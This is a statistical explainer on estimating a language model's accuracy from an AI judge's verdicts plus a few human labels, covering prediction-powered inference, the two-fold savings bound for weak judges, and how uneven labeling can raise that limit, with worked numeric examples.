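# Can uncertainty-guided human labeling save more than half the labels when the AI judge is weak?

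## Estimating a model's accuracy from an AI judge and a few human labels

Developers usually measure a language model's accuracy as the share of a large set of questions it answers correctly. A short program can grade multiple-choice answers, but an expert has to read each piece of medical advice, legal draft or long proof, which is slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore have a second language model grade the answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The second model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Statisticians have developed ways to combine many machine grades with a small number of expert grades, giving an estimate as trustworthy as one from experts alone while using less of their time. The time saved depends on how good the machine grades are, and may also depend on which answers the experts read.

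### A running case

For example, the model being tested, called the *evaluated model*, answers 10,000 questions. An AI judge scores all the answers, and the budget covers expert checks of 400 of them. A *human label* is the expert's score for one answer, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it counts as the truth. The *verdict* is the judge's score for the same answer, here also 1 or 0. The goal is to estimate *b*, the evaluated model's true accuracy.

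Suppose that experts with unlimited time would find 8,000 of the answers right, so that b is 80%, and that the verdicts line up with their labels like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 6,800 | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Answer is wrong | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human label, here (6,800 + 1,200) / 10,000, or 80%. On questions with two possible answers, it equals the judge's own accuracy in answering them. With more options it can be higher, because a judge that picks one wrong answer will still correctly fail a model that picks a different wrong answer.

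The *chance of correctness*, η, is the probability that an answer is right given everything known before an expert checks it, such as the judge's verdict and confidence, and perhaps the topic. If only the verdict is known, η is 6,800/7,600, about 0.89, after a pass and exactly 0.50 after a fail. The *item spread*, σ = √(η(1−η)), is the standard deviation of the label the expert has yet to give. It is 0.31 for a passed answer and 0.50, the largest possible value, for a failed one, so the expert's label is harder to predict after a fail.

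For judges that report probabilities and not just verdicts, a second useful measure is *soft agreement*, the average probability that η assigns to the true label. It equals 1 − 2·E[η(1−η)], where E is the average over answers, and is 0.74 in the running case. The *weak-judge condition* holds when either the agreement rate or the soft agreement after recalibration is at most b. Recalibration replaces each probability the judge reports with the actual frequency of right answers at that value. The running case narrowly meets the condition. Many evaluations of the newest models plausibly will too, because the available judges are older or weaker than the models they grade.

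### Why the judge's average misleads

The cheapest estimate of b is the share of answers the judge passes, in this case 76%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this share estimates the judge's pass rate and not the model's accuracy. The two are related by

pass rate = b × (share of right answers passed) + (1 − b) × (share of wrong answers passed),

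which gives 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76. The missing four points are not sampling noise. With 10,000 verdicts the usual 95% interval runs from about 75.2% to 76.8%, and with a million verdicts it would close in on 76%, the wrong number. The bias would vanish if the wrongly passed answers (800) happened to equal the wrongly failed ones (1,200) in number, but nobody can find that out without human labels.

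A high agreement rate does not guarantee an accurate score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement rate r can misstate a model's accuracy by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge with 80% agreement could report 100% by passing every answer, or 60% by failing a quarter of the right ones. The agreement rate alone guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 40 points in this case. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so the agreement rate would have to exceed 99% for every model in the comparison. The ranking can even be reversed. This happens on two-option questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those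 additional right answers as errors, so the best model receives the lowest score.

The bias can be large in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) audited 33 judge configurations on 4,501 AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the occupation had rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A check on ordering would have missed the problem, because most of the judges ordered responses better than chance, and 25 of the 33 put at least 60% of pairs in the workers' order. Each response had only one worker's rating, so it is hard to attribute any single disagreement to the judge, but rating noise that averages out would not produce gaps this large.

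### Correcting the judge with human labels

The 400 expert labels allow a correction. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average on the answers nobody checked and adds the average gap between label and verdict on the answers the experts did check:

estimate = (average verdict on the N unlabeled answers) + (average of label − verdict on the n labeled answers).

If the experts label a random sample, the second term estimates the negative of the judge's bias, so adding it cancels the bias on average. The estimate therefore centers on b however inaccurate the judge is. Before LLM judges existed, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) introduced an estimator of this type using automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. The estimator cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%.

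The savings were small because an unbiased estimate can still be an imprecise one. The variance of the prediction-powered estimate is

Var(verdict)/N + Var(label − verdict)/n.

With thousands of unlabeled answers, the first term is close to zero. The second term depends on how closely the judge's verdict follows the human label from answer to answer, and collecting more verdicts does not reduce it.

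Suppose the experts mark 324 of their 400 answers right (81%), and the judge passed 308 of the same 400 (77%) and 76% of the other 9,600. The estimate is 76% + (81% − 77%) = 80%, with a standard error of 2.27 percentage points. If the evaluators had ignored the judge and averaged the 400 labels, the standard error would have been 2.00 points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. This happened because the label minus the verdict is +1 on 12% of answers and −1 on 8%, which gives it a variance of 0.198, larger than the labels' own variance of 0.16.

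Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repair this with a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

estimate = (average label) + λ × (average verdict on unlabeled answers − average verdict on labeled answers).

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it applies the full correction from the judge. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of label and verdict divided by (1 + n/N) × Var(verdict), which is 0.38 in the running case. The estimate becomes 81% + 0.38 × (76% − 77%) = 80.6%, and the standard error falls to 1.82 points. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. But evaluators have to estimate λ from the same few labels, and Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, caution that this can add a lot of noise when the sample is small.

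An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, estimates how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones, then solves the pass-rate formula for b. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimator has higher variance than even untuned prediction-powered inference. For 0/1 verdicts, they also show that tuned prediction-powered inference is as precise as any well-behaved method in large samples, provided the labeled answers are a uniform random draw.

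### From variance to labels saved

The *savings factor*, τ, is the variance of a plain average of human labels divided by the variance of the method's estimate, at the same number of human labels. Because the variance of a plain average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, τ is also how many times as many labels a plain random sample would need for the same precision. For the tuned estimate in the running case, τ is 1.21, so 400 labels give the same precision as about 482 labels in a plain average.

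The share of labels saved is 1 − 1/τ. A τ of 1.21 saves 17%, a τ of 2 saves 50%, and a τ of 5 saves 80%.

Under uniform sampling, τ depends on the correlation between label and verdict. Chaganty and colleagues calculate that a τ of 2 requires a correlation of at least 0.707, and more if human raters are inconsistent. In the running case the correlation is 0.42. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that as the pool of verdicts grows, the number of human labels needed falls toward a floor of n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the number a plain sample would need and ρ is the correlation between the label and the best prediction of it from the judge's ratings. To match 400 plain labels in the running case, experts must still supply about 329, however many answers the judge scores.

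### When some answers are likelier to get a label

So far every answer has had the same 4% chance of reaching an expert, which is *uniform labeling*. Under *active labeling*, the chance depends on the judge's uncertainty. In the running case, an answer the judge failed is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is a reason to send more of the failed answers to the experts. If half the budget goes to them, the experts label 200 of the 2,400 failed answers, a chance of 1 in 12, and 200 of the 7,600 passed answers, or 1 in 38.

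The plain average of these 400 labels would be far too low because doubtful answers are overrepresented. Around 100 of the answers the judge failed and 179 of those it passed would turn out right, for an average of 70%. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by multiplying each label by 1 divided by its chance of being selected. The 100 right answers among the fails count 12 times each and stand for 1,200 answers, while the 179 among the passes count 38 times each and stand for about 6,800. The estimate is therefore 8,000 right out of 10,000, or 80%. Kim stresses that the evaluators know these chances exactly because they set them, which keeps the estimate valid even when the judge predicts human labels poorly.

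Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, join this weighting to the judge's verdicts. Every answer contributes its verdict, and a labeled answer also contributes (label − verdict)/π, where π was its chance of getting a label. An answer's gap enters with probability π and weight 1/π, which multiply to 1, so on average each gap counts exactly once and the estimate stays unbiased. If π is the same for all answers, the formula turns back into untuned prediction-powered inference. The variance, for a pool of M answers, is

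(1/M) × { Var(label) + E[(label − verdict)² × (1/π − 1)] }.

Where the verdict is correct, the second term is zero and a label doesn't improve the estimate. Where the verdict is wrong, the term grows as π shrinks. An ideal rule would send experts only the judge's mistakes, but the evaluators don't know which verdicts are wrong, so they use the judge's uncertainty as a guide. This guide can fail on *hidden errors*, answers on which the judge is confident and wrong. If such an answer had a 1 in 500 chance of a label and an expert checks it, that one label moves the estimate by 500/10,000, or five percentage points. Setting the chance to zero would leave the error permanently uncorrected. Tuning λ can limit such large shifts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a separate λ for each pair of models it compares, which can shrink when the judge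 is inaccurate on that pair and can also be set to reduce the variance from very large weights.

A simpler way to organize uneven labeling is to sort the answers into groups, or *strata*, before any expert sees them: by verdict, by band of judge confidence, by topic. The evaluators fix a quota of labels for each stratum, draw that many answers from it at random, and average the labels. They then combine the averages using each stratum's share of the whole pool. Liu and colleagues point out that this estimate is unbiased even if the quotas are lopsided, because the weights come from the sizes of the strata and not from the number of labels in them. (They aim at the average of the fixed pool, where Dorner and colleagues aim at the wider population of questions behind it. With 4% of the pool labeled, the choice changes the variances in the running case by less than a tenth.)

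*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, here 304 for the passed answers and 96 for the failed ones. The standard error is 1.82 points, the same as for tuned prediction-powered inference, because both methods use the same single verdict per answer. The half-and-half split gives 1.86, so giving the doubtful answers too many extra labels can reduce precision. *Neyman allocation*, the classical rule for choosing the quotas, sets each one in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here it would give the failed answers 136 labels.

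Kim works through a case with two strata of 500 answers each, in which the judge accounts for 80% of the variance of human ratings in one stratum and 30% in the other. The best quotas are 33 and 61 labels, and these 94 labels give the same precision as 200 plain labels. This saves more than half the labels, but very little of the saving comes from the uneven quotas. By the same formula, giving all 1,000 answers the same chance of being labeled would require about 101 labels. The judge in this example is also good, accounting for 55% of the variance on average.

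Dorner and colleagues prove that when the weak-judge condition holds and human labels are sampled uniformly, τ is at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half of the labels. They add that cleverer sampling might do somewhat better. Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% against classical methods, a τ above 5, but their data came from opinion surveys, census analysis and protein research, not from judges grading stronger models. Does the limit of 2 still hold when the judge is weak and the labels are sampled non-uniformly?

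## Why uniform labeling with a weak judge saves at most half the labels

The factor-of-2 limit follows from two results by Dorner and colleagues. First, no unbiased method can use a judge's verdicts to save more labels than tuned prediction-powered inference does, so the savings depend only on how closely the verdicts correlate with the labels. Second, a weak judge's verdicts cannot correlate closely with the labels.

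### Why no unbiased method does better

Three numbers describe how 0/1 verdicts relate to 0/1 labels: the model's accuracy b, the share p of right answers that the judge passes, and the share q of wrong answers that it fails. In the running case they are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60. The evaluators don't know these numbers in advance. They see n answers with both a label and a verdict, and N more with only a verdict.

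Verdicts without labels can only be used to estimate the pass rate, and many combinations of b, p and q produce the same pass rate. The 76% in the running case would also fit a model that is right only 60% of the time, graded by a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. More unlabeled verdicts would not help distinguish the two cases.

If the evaluators knew p and q, they would hardly need experts. The 10,000 verdicts alone would give b with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, compared with 2.00 points for a plain average of 400 labels. But a judge's error rates can differ greatly from one evaluated model to the next, so the evaluators need expert labels to estimate them for each model.

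Dorner and colleagues measure the resulting loss with the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem that limits how precise an unbiased estimator can be. The bound depends on the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed data changes when the unknown parameters change. If a small change in b would make the data much less likely, the data contain a lot of information about b.

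Each labeled answer falls into one of four cells (right or wrong, passed or failed), and each unlabeled answer into one of two (passed or failed). Because the answers are independent draws, their information adds up: n times the information in one label–verdict pair, plus N times the information in one verdict. With three unknowns the total is a 3 × 3 matrix. Inverting it gives the lowest possible variance for an unbiased estimate of b, after allowing for the fact that p and q are unknown too. The algebra is long enough that the authors used a computer algebra system, but the result is short:

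Var(label)/n − [N / (n(N + n))] × Cov(label, verdict)² / Var(verdict).

This is exactly the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight λ. It follows that no unbiased estimator using the same data can have a lower variance, which is the paper's Theorem 5. As N grows, the expression approaches (1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b)/n, where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. Therefore

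τ ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²).

In the running case, where ρ² is 0.178, this limit is 1.22.

Chen and colleagues' large-sample result agrees with this, although they reached it with different mathematics and a slightly different setup. They flip a coin to decide whether to label each answer, while Dorner and colleagues fix the number of labels beforehand. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) shows that this difference does not matter in large samples, because both setups have the same lowest possible variance.

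### Why a weak judge's verdicts correlate poorly with the labels

Theorem 6 applies when the agreement rate is at least one half and at most b. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts on a share b of the answers, so a weak judge's verdicts, taken at face value, predict labels no better than the rule "every answer is right". The lower limit of one half excludes judges that are usually wrong, because evaluators could reverse their verdicts, and reversing the verdicts of a judge that always disagreed with the experts would give every label correctly.

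Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 1/2. Substituting this into the inequality for τ gives the two-fold bound in Corollary 7, τ ≤ 2.

To prove Theorem 6, Dorner and colleagues write ρ² as a function of the agreement rate, the gap between agreement and b, and q. They then check every point where the function could reach its maximum. ρ² is highest when the judge never passes a wrong answer and its agreement rate equals b, the highest value the condition allows. In that case, ρ² is (2b − 1)/(2b), which approaches 1/2 as b approaches 1.

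### A shorter proof and a tighter limit

The argument below checks the bound without calculus, using the chance of correctness, η. It is a calculation from published formulas, and its limit of 2b is slightly tighter than the theorem's.

Once the verdict is known, the variance left in an answer's label is η(1 − η), the square of the item spread. *MEC* (2026), a paper on estimating averages from many predictions and a few labels, gives the lowest large-sample variance under random labeling as

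(1/M) × { Var(η) + E[η(1 − η)]/f },

where M is the number of answers in the pool and f is the share that get a label. Since fM is the number of labels n, the second term comes to E[η(1 − η)]/n. The first term vanishes as the pool grows. A plain average of n labels has variance b(1 − b)/n, so with a large pool the best possible savings factor is

τ = b(1 − b) / E[η(1 − η)].

In the running case this is 0.16/0.132, or 1.22, the same figure that the correlation gives.

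The weak-judge condition now enters through soft agreement, which equals 1 − 2·E[η(1 − η)]. If soft agreement is at most b, then E[η(1 − η)] is at least (1 − b)/2. Substituting this into the formula for τ gives

τ ≤ b(1 − b) × 2/(1 − b) = 2b.

If the evaluators know only that the *agreement rate* is at most b, they still need to show that soft agreement is at most b. Someone who sees only a 0/1 verdict has four possible rules for guessing the label: follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess "right", or always guess "wrong". If the agreement rate lies between one half and b, the best of these rules is correct on a share b of the answers. Soft agreement is the success rate of a person who guesses "right" with probability η and "wrong" otherwise. Such a person can't do better than one who always picks the likelier label, so soft agreement is also at most b. Dorner and colleagues prove the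 same implication in Proposition 9, with longer algebra.

They do not state the limit 2b as a theorem. Their proof for graded scores does contain an equivalent inequality, ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), before they replace b with 1 to get a limit that holds for every model. The difference is small for very accurate models and large for mediocre ones:

| True accuracy b | Highest τ with a weak judge | Largest share of labels saved |
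|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.20 | 17% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 29% |
| 80% | 1.60 | 38% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 95% | 1.90 | 47% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 49% |

A weak judge can therefore save nearly half the labels only if the evaluated model is almost always right. If the model is right half the time, a weak judge saves no labels.

### Four judges of the same model

Weak judges can fall far below the upper limit of 2b. Suppose the evaluated model answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, so b is 90%. The table compares four judges that meet the weak-judge condition, with τ calculated for a very large pool.

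| Judge | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Passes everything | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Passes 90% at random | 8,100 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 82% | 1.00 |
| Outclassed | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 80% | 1.01 |

The strict judge reaches the limit. It passes 80% of the answers, all of them right, and flags the other 20%, half of them right. Label variance is zero for the passed answers and 0.25 for the flagged ones, so E[η(1 − η)] is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The plain variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and 0.09/0.05 is 1.8, a saving of 44%. At any accuracy above one half, a judge reaches 2b if it flags every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Under uniform labeling, about 320 of 400 expert labels would go to passed answers, all of which turn out to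 be right. Uneven labeling could reduce this waste.

The judge that passes everything has the same 90% agreement rate but saves nothing, because it gives every answer the same verdict. The random judge also saves nothing, even though it agrees with the experts on 82% of answers and its 90% pass rate equals the model's true accuracy. Confirming that the two rates are equal takes as many expert labels as measuring b directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that saves nothing exists for every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, so a high agreement rate alone does not guarantee any saving.

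The outclassed judge is more realistic. It answers each two-option question itself and passes the model's answer if the two match. The model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on 1,000 questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge fails those 1,000 correct answers and no others. On the remaining 1,000 questions, both are wrong. Because there are only two options, they picked the same wrong answer, so the judge passes all of the model's wrong answers.

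This judge differs from the strict judge only in that it passes the 1,000 wrong answers instead of failing them. This change cuts the saving from 44% to about 1%. The correlation between verdict and label turns negative, because every failed answer is now right. But there are too few failed answers to help much, and each of the 9,000 passed answers still has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

Proposition 11 shows in general that if a judge is right more than half the time and the model is right wherever the judge is, then ρ² is at most 1/9 and τ is at most 1.125, which saves at most 11% of the labels. This limit comes from the case where the judge is right on half the questions and the model is right on three quarters. The judge passes 75% of the answers, of which two thirds are right, and fails 25%, all of them right. E[η(1 − η)] is then 0.75 × 2/9, about 0.167, and the plain variance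 is 0.1875. The limit falls as the judge improves. The same arrangement can reverse a ranking of models, so a judge whose uncorrected scores are misleading in this way is also of little use after correction.

Developers tend to improve models broadly, and Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a better classifier is mostly better item by item. This suggests that real weak judges resemble the outclassed judge more than the strict one on two-option questions. The resemblance weakens with more options because the judge and the model can be wrong in different ways.

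*Balanced agreement*, the average of p and q, is a more useful measure than the agreement rate. It is 94% for the strict judge, 50% for the judge that passes everything and for the random one, and 44% for the outclassed one. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most the absolute value of 2 × (balanced agreement) − 1. So a judge with balanced agreement near 50% is nearly useless under uniform labeling, however high its ordinary agreement rate.

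### Judges that report a probability

Many judges can give a probability instead of a pass or fail, and this can help. Suppose the judge in the running case sorts its 7,600 passes into 5,000 confident ones, of which 100 are wrong, and 2,600 less confident ones, of which 700 are wrong. The pass/fail verdicts stay the same, but τ rises from 1.22 to 1.32 because the confident passes now have very little variance. Soft agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.76, still below b.

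Theorem 10 extends the limit to scores like these. If soft agreement after recalibration is at most b, then ρ² is at most 1/2 and tuned prediction-powered inference has a τ of at most 2. Recalibration can't lower the correlation, because the recalibrated score has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction of the label made from the original score. It is therefore enough to prove the limit for recalibrated scores. Their mean squared error is E[η(1 − η)], so the short proof above applies.

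This theorem covers only prediction-powered inference, whereas Theorem 5, for 0/1 verdicts, covers all unbiased estimators. Dorner and colleagues explain that a score with many possible values makes the likelihood too complicated for their earlier Cramér–Rao argument. The restriction matters because tuned prediction-powered inference multiplies every score by the same λ, which can't correct a score that is, for example, accurate at the top of its range and badly overconfident in the middle. Chen and colleagues show that learning a more flexible correction can lower the variance in such cases.

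Later results close most of this gap. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance if its predictions are calibrated. The formula from *MEC* gives that variance for any kind of score, so the limit of 2b also applies to flexible corrections, as long as the labeled sample is large and soft agreement is at most b. A version of the limit that covers every unbiased estimator in small samples remains unproven.

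### Judges somewhat better than the model

The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. Dorner and colleagues also prove that τ is at most 2/ε when the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the evaluated model, with ε between 0 and 1. For 0/1 verdicts, this result requires the agreement rate and b to both be at least one half. If the model errs on 10% of questions and the judge misjudges 5% of answers, ε is 0.5 and the limit is 4. Keeping b in the formula, as before, gives 2b/ε, or 3.6.

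A judge with these error rates might pass 85% of the answers, all of them right, and fail the other 15%, two thirds of them wrong. Its τ is 2.7, which saves 63% of the labels under ordinary uniform labeling. Any report of savings above one half must therefore state the judge's agreement rate, because a judge with half the model's error rate can produce such savings even with uniform labeling.

### What the result assumes

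The bound is a mathematical theorem, so real evaluations can exceed it only if one of its assumptions fails. The main ones are these:

- The labeled answers are a uniform random sample, and the draws are independent of one another. In particular, the evaluators do not use the verdicts, or the labels they already have, to decide which answer goes to an expert next. The Dorner and colleagues conference paper of 2025 left part of this implicit, and the revision of January 2026 added the words "IID" (independent and identically distributed) and "non-adaptive".
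- The estimator is unbiased whatever the true values of b, p and q. Evaluators who borrow p and q from an earlier model can get a much smaller standard error, but their estimate will be wrong if the judge treats the new model differently.
- The estimator does not model individual prompts. It uses labels and verdicts, and ignores what each question is about.
- The judge is weak on average over the whole pool. It may still be strong on some kinds of question.

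Using a question's topic can make a large difference in principle. In the running case, the judge fails 1,200 right answers and 1,200 wrong ones. If the right ones were all about history and the wrong ones all about chemistry, the verdict and topic together would show whether each failed answer was right. Soft agreement would rise to 0.86, above b, and τ would be 2.2. The formula for τ would still be correct, but the weak-judge condition would no longer hold, because η has to include everything the evaluators know before labeling.

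The weak-judge condition can also fail for a judge that is worse than the model at answering the questions. Suppose that on four-option questions the model is right 60% of the time and the judge 55% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each wrong pick is random. The judge then agrees with the correct grade on 67% of the model's answers. The theorem does not apply, even though τ is only 1.19.

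The theorem as stated also leaves out models that are right less than half the time, as is common on very hard tests. Swapping the roles of right and wrong answers extends the theorem to these models. If the agreement rate is between one half and 1 − b, then τ is at most 2(1 − b). For a model that is right 20% of the time, a judge with at most 80% agreement can save at most 38% of the labels.

The proof does not require the judge to be a language model. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit also applies to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model. They add that the limit will not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized grader, because the judge can then be more reliable than the model it grades.

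They note that their results "pertain to uniform sampling rather than more sophisticated sampling strategies". They say stratified sampling might do better because a judge that is weak overall may be strong within some strata, though their own measurements suggest this is rare for leading models. Theorem 5 still holds inside each stratum if the experts label a uniform sample of it. It limits how much the judge's verdicts can add to the labels in that stratum, but not how many labels the stratum receives.

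The short proof depends on uniform labeling in the same place. It divides the average leftover variance, E[η(1 − η)], by a labeling share f that is the same for every answer. For the strict judge, experts therefore check answers with no variance left at the same rate as answers with even odds. If f can differ between these two groups, the step from the weak-judge condition to τ ≤ 2b is no longer valid.

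## How far uneven labeling can raise the limit

Suppose the evaluators can give each answer its own chance π of reaching an expert. If the estimate also uses the chance of correctness η as its prediction, in place of the judge's raw verdict, the variance formula of Zrnic and Candès becomes

(1/M) × { Var(η) + E[σ²/π] },

where M is the number of answers in the pool and σ is the item spread. Statisticians call this kind of data collection *two-phase sampling*: a cheap measurement of everything, followed by an expensive measurement of a chosen part. A standard result in that field is that, for given labeling chances, no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples. The evaluators can therefore improve only by choosing better chances.

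It helps to split each chance into two factors, π = (n/M) × r. Here n is the expected number of labels, and r is the answer's relative chance, which averages 1 over the pool. An answer with r = 2 is twice as likely to get a label as the average answer. In a very large pool the first term of the variance vanishes, which leaves

E[σ²/r] / n.

### Labels in proportion to the spread

The best r follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that (E[XY])² is at most E[X²] × E[Y²]. With X = σ/√r and Y = √r, it gives

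(E[σ])² ≤ E[σ²/r] × E[r] = E[σ²/r],

because r averages 1. No choice of chances can bring the variance below (E[σ])²/n, and r = σ/E[σ] reaches that value. An answer with twice the spread should be twice as likely to get a label. Jerzy Neyman published the rule for strata in 1934, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives this derivation for individual prompts.

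Uniform labeling sets r = 1 for every answer, so its variance is E[σ²]/n. Dividing one variance by the other gives the gain from uneven labeling:

τ(best uneven) = τ(uniform) × (1 + CV²).

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of σ across answers divided by the mean of σ. If every answer is equally hard to predict, CV is zero and uneven labeling gains nothing. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for any cheap rater, since its best active rule becomes uniform labeling when the rater's expected squared error is the same on every item.

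In the running case, the spreads of 0.31 for a pass and 0.50 for a fail are too similar for uneven labeling to help much. The factor 1 + CV² is 1.05, so τ rises only from 1.22 to 1.28, and the share of labels saved from 18% to 22%.

The gain is larger when this judge also reports its confidence. The spread is 0.14 for its 5,000 confident passes, 0.44 for its 2,600 other passes and 0.50 for its fails. This makes 1 + CV² equal to 1.30 and raises τ from 1.32 to 1.72. The judge is still weak, and under uniform labeling no weak judge of this model could have a τ above 2b, or 1.60.

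### Overweighting the doubtful answers

The rule uses the standard deviation, and a measure that falls off faster can easily make the labeling too uneven. The table shows four ways to split 400 labels among the three groups, with τ calculated for a very large pool.

| Quota in proportion to | Confident passes | Other passes | Fails | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 | 104 | 96 | 1.32 |
| Size × σ (Neyman) | 92 | 151 | 157 | 1.72 |
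| Size × σ² | 32 | 169 | 198 | 1.32 |
| Size × chance that the likelier label is wrong | 20 | 140 | 240 | 1.00 |

Quotas based on the variance σ² are no better than quotas based on size alone. This is true for any judge, as long as every group has nonzero variance, because setting r = σ²/E[σ²] makes E[σ²/r] equal to E[σ²], the same value that quotas based on size give.

The last row is worse still, because its 20 labels on confident passes have to stand for 5,000 answers, and each wrong answer the experts find there moves the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. This row follows the rule that Zrnic and Candès suggest for 0/1 labels, which makes the chance of labeling an answer proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. When the predicted probabilities are accurate and never exactly 0 or 1, this rule gives a variance of a(1 − a)/n, where a is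 the success rate of always guessing the likelier label. In this example, "right" is always at least as likely as "wrong", so a equals b and the rule saves no labels.

Mixing the rules recovers most of the loss. Averaging the first and last rows gives 110, 122 and 168 labels and a τ of 1.67, close to the best possible.

### A ceiling of b/(1 − b)

The weak-judge condition limits how small E[σ] can be. The spread of a 0/1 label is never more than 1/2, so σ² is at most σ/2, or equivalently σ is at least 2σ². Averaging over the pool gives

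E[σ] ≥ 2 × E[σ²] = 1 − soft agreement.

If soft agreement is at most b, then E[σ] is at least 1 − b, and

τ = b(1 − b) / (E[σ])² ≤ b(1 − b) / (1 − b)² = b/(1 − b).

This ceiling is a calculation that combines Neyman's rule with Dorner and colleagues' link between soft agreement and squared error, and it is not one of their theorems. The soft agreement has to include everything that guides the labeling, such as the judge's confidence and the topic.

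| True accuracy b | Highest τ, uniform labeling | Highest τ, uneven labeling | Largest share saved, uneven labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.60 | 4.00 | 75% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 9.00 | 89% |
| 95% | 1.90 | 19.00 | 95% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 99.00 | 99% |

Uneven labeling can break the two-fold bound, but only if the model's accuracy is above two thirds or below one third. Between those values, a weak judge can never save more than half the labels, however the evaluators place them. For a model that is right 60% of the time, it can save at most a third. The result for models that are right less than half the time comes from swapping right and wrong answers. If the model's accuracy is b and soft agreement is at most 1 − b, the ceiling is (1 − b)/b, so a model that is right on 20% of a hard test has a ceiling of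 4.

The ceiling also rises quickly once the judge is better than the model. If the judge's soft error rate (1 minus its soft agreement) is at least ε times the model's error rate, E[σ] is at least ε(1 − b), and the ceiling becomes b/(ε²(1 − b)). Halving the judge's soft error rate therefore quadruples the ceiling, but only doubles the limit under uniform labeling.

### From 1.8 to 9

The strict judge from the previous section, which never passes a wrong answer, reaches the ceiling. The model's accuracy is 90%, and σ is 0 for the 8,000 passed answers and 0.5 for the 2,000 flagged ones. E[σ] is therefore 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, which equals 1 − b. The best design labels only flagged answers.

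The estimate is then simple to compute. The evaluators count the 8,000 passed answers as right and add 2,000 times the share of right answers among the flagged ones that the experts checked. For a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and ignoring the limited size of the pool, they need

- 1,000 labels with a plain random sample,
- 556 labels with the judge and uniform labeling (τ = 1.8),
- 111 labels with the judge and all labels on flagged answers (τ = 9).

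The second and third designs have the same precision because only about 111 of the 556 uniform labels go to flagged answers, and the other 445 add no precision.

At a given accuracy, no other kind of weak judge reaches the ceiling. It requires every answer to have a spread of either 0 or 0.5, so that σ equals 2σ² everywhere, and it requires soft agreement to equal b. Together these leave a judge that settles most answers as certainly right, has no idea about the rest, and never identifies an answer as certainly wrong. Other weak judges fall short, often by a lot:

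| Judge | b | τ, uniform | 1 + CV² | τ, best uneven | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running case, verdict only | 80% | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 4 |
| Running case, with confidence | 80% | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 4 |
| Passes everything | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Outclassed | 90% | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 9 |
| Strict | 90% | 1.80 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 9 |

The experts can skip the 1,000 answers that the outclassed judge marks wrong, since all of them are right. But the other 9,000 each have an 11% chance of being wrong, so the evaluators can't tell which to check first. Uneven labeling raises the saving from 1% to 11%.

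### Which assumption each design drops

Common designs drop different assumptions of the two-fold bound, and not all of them gain access to the higher ceiling.

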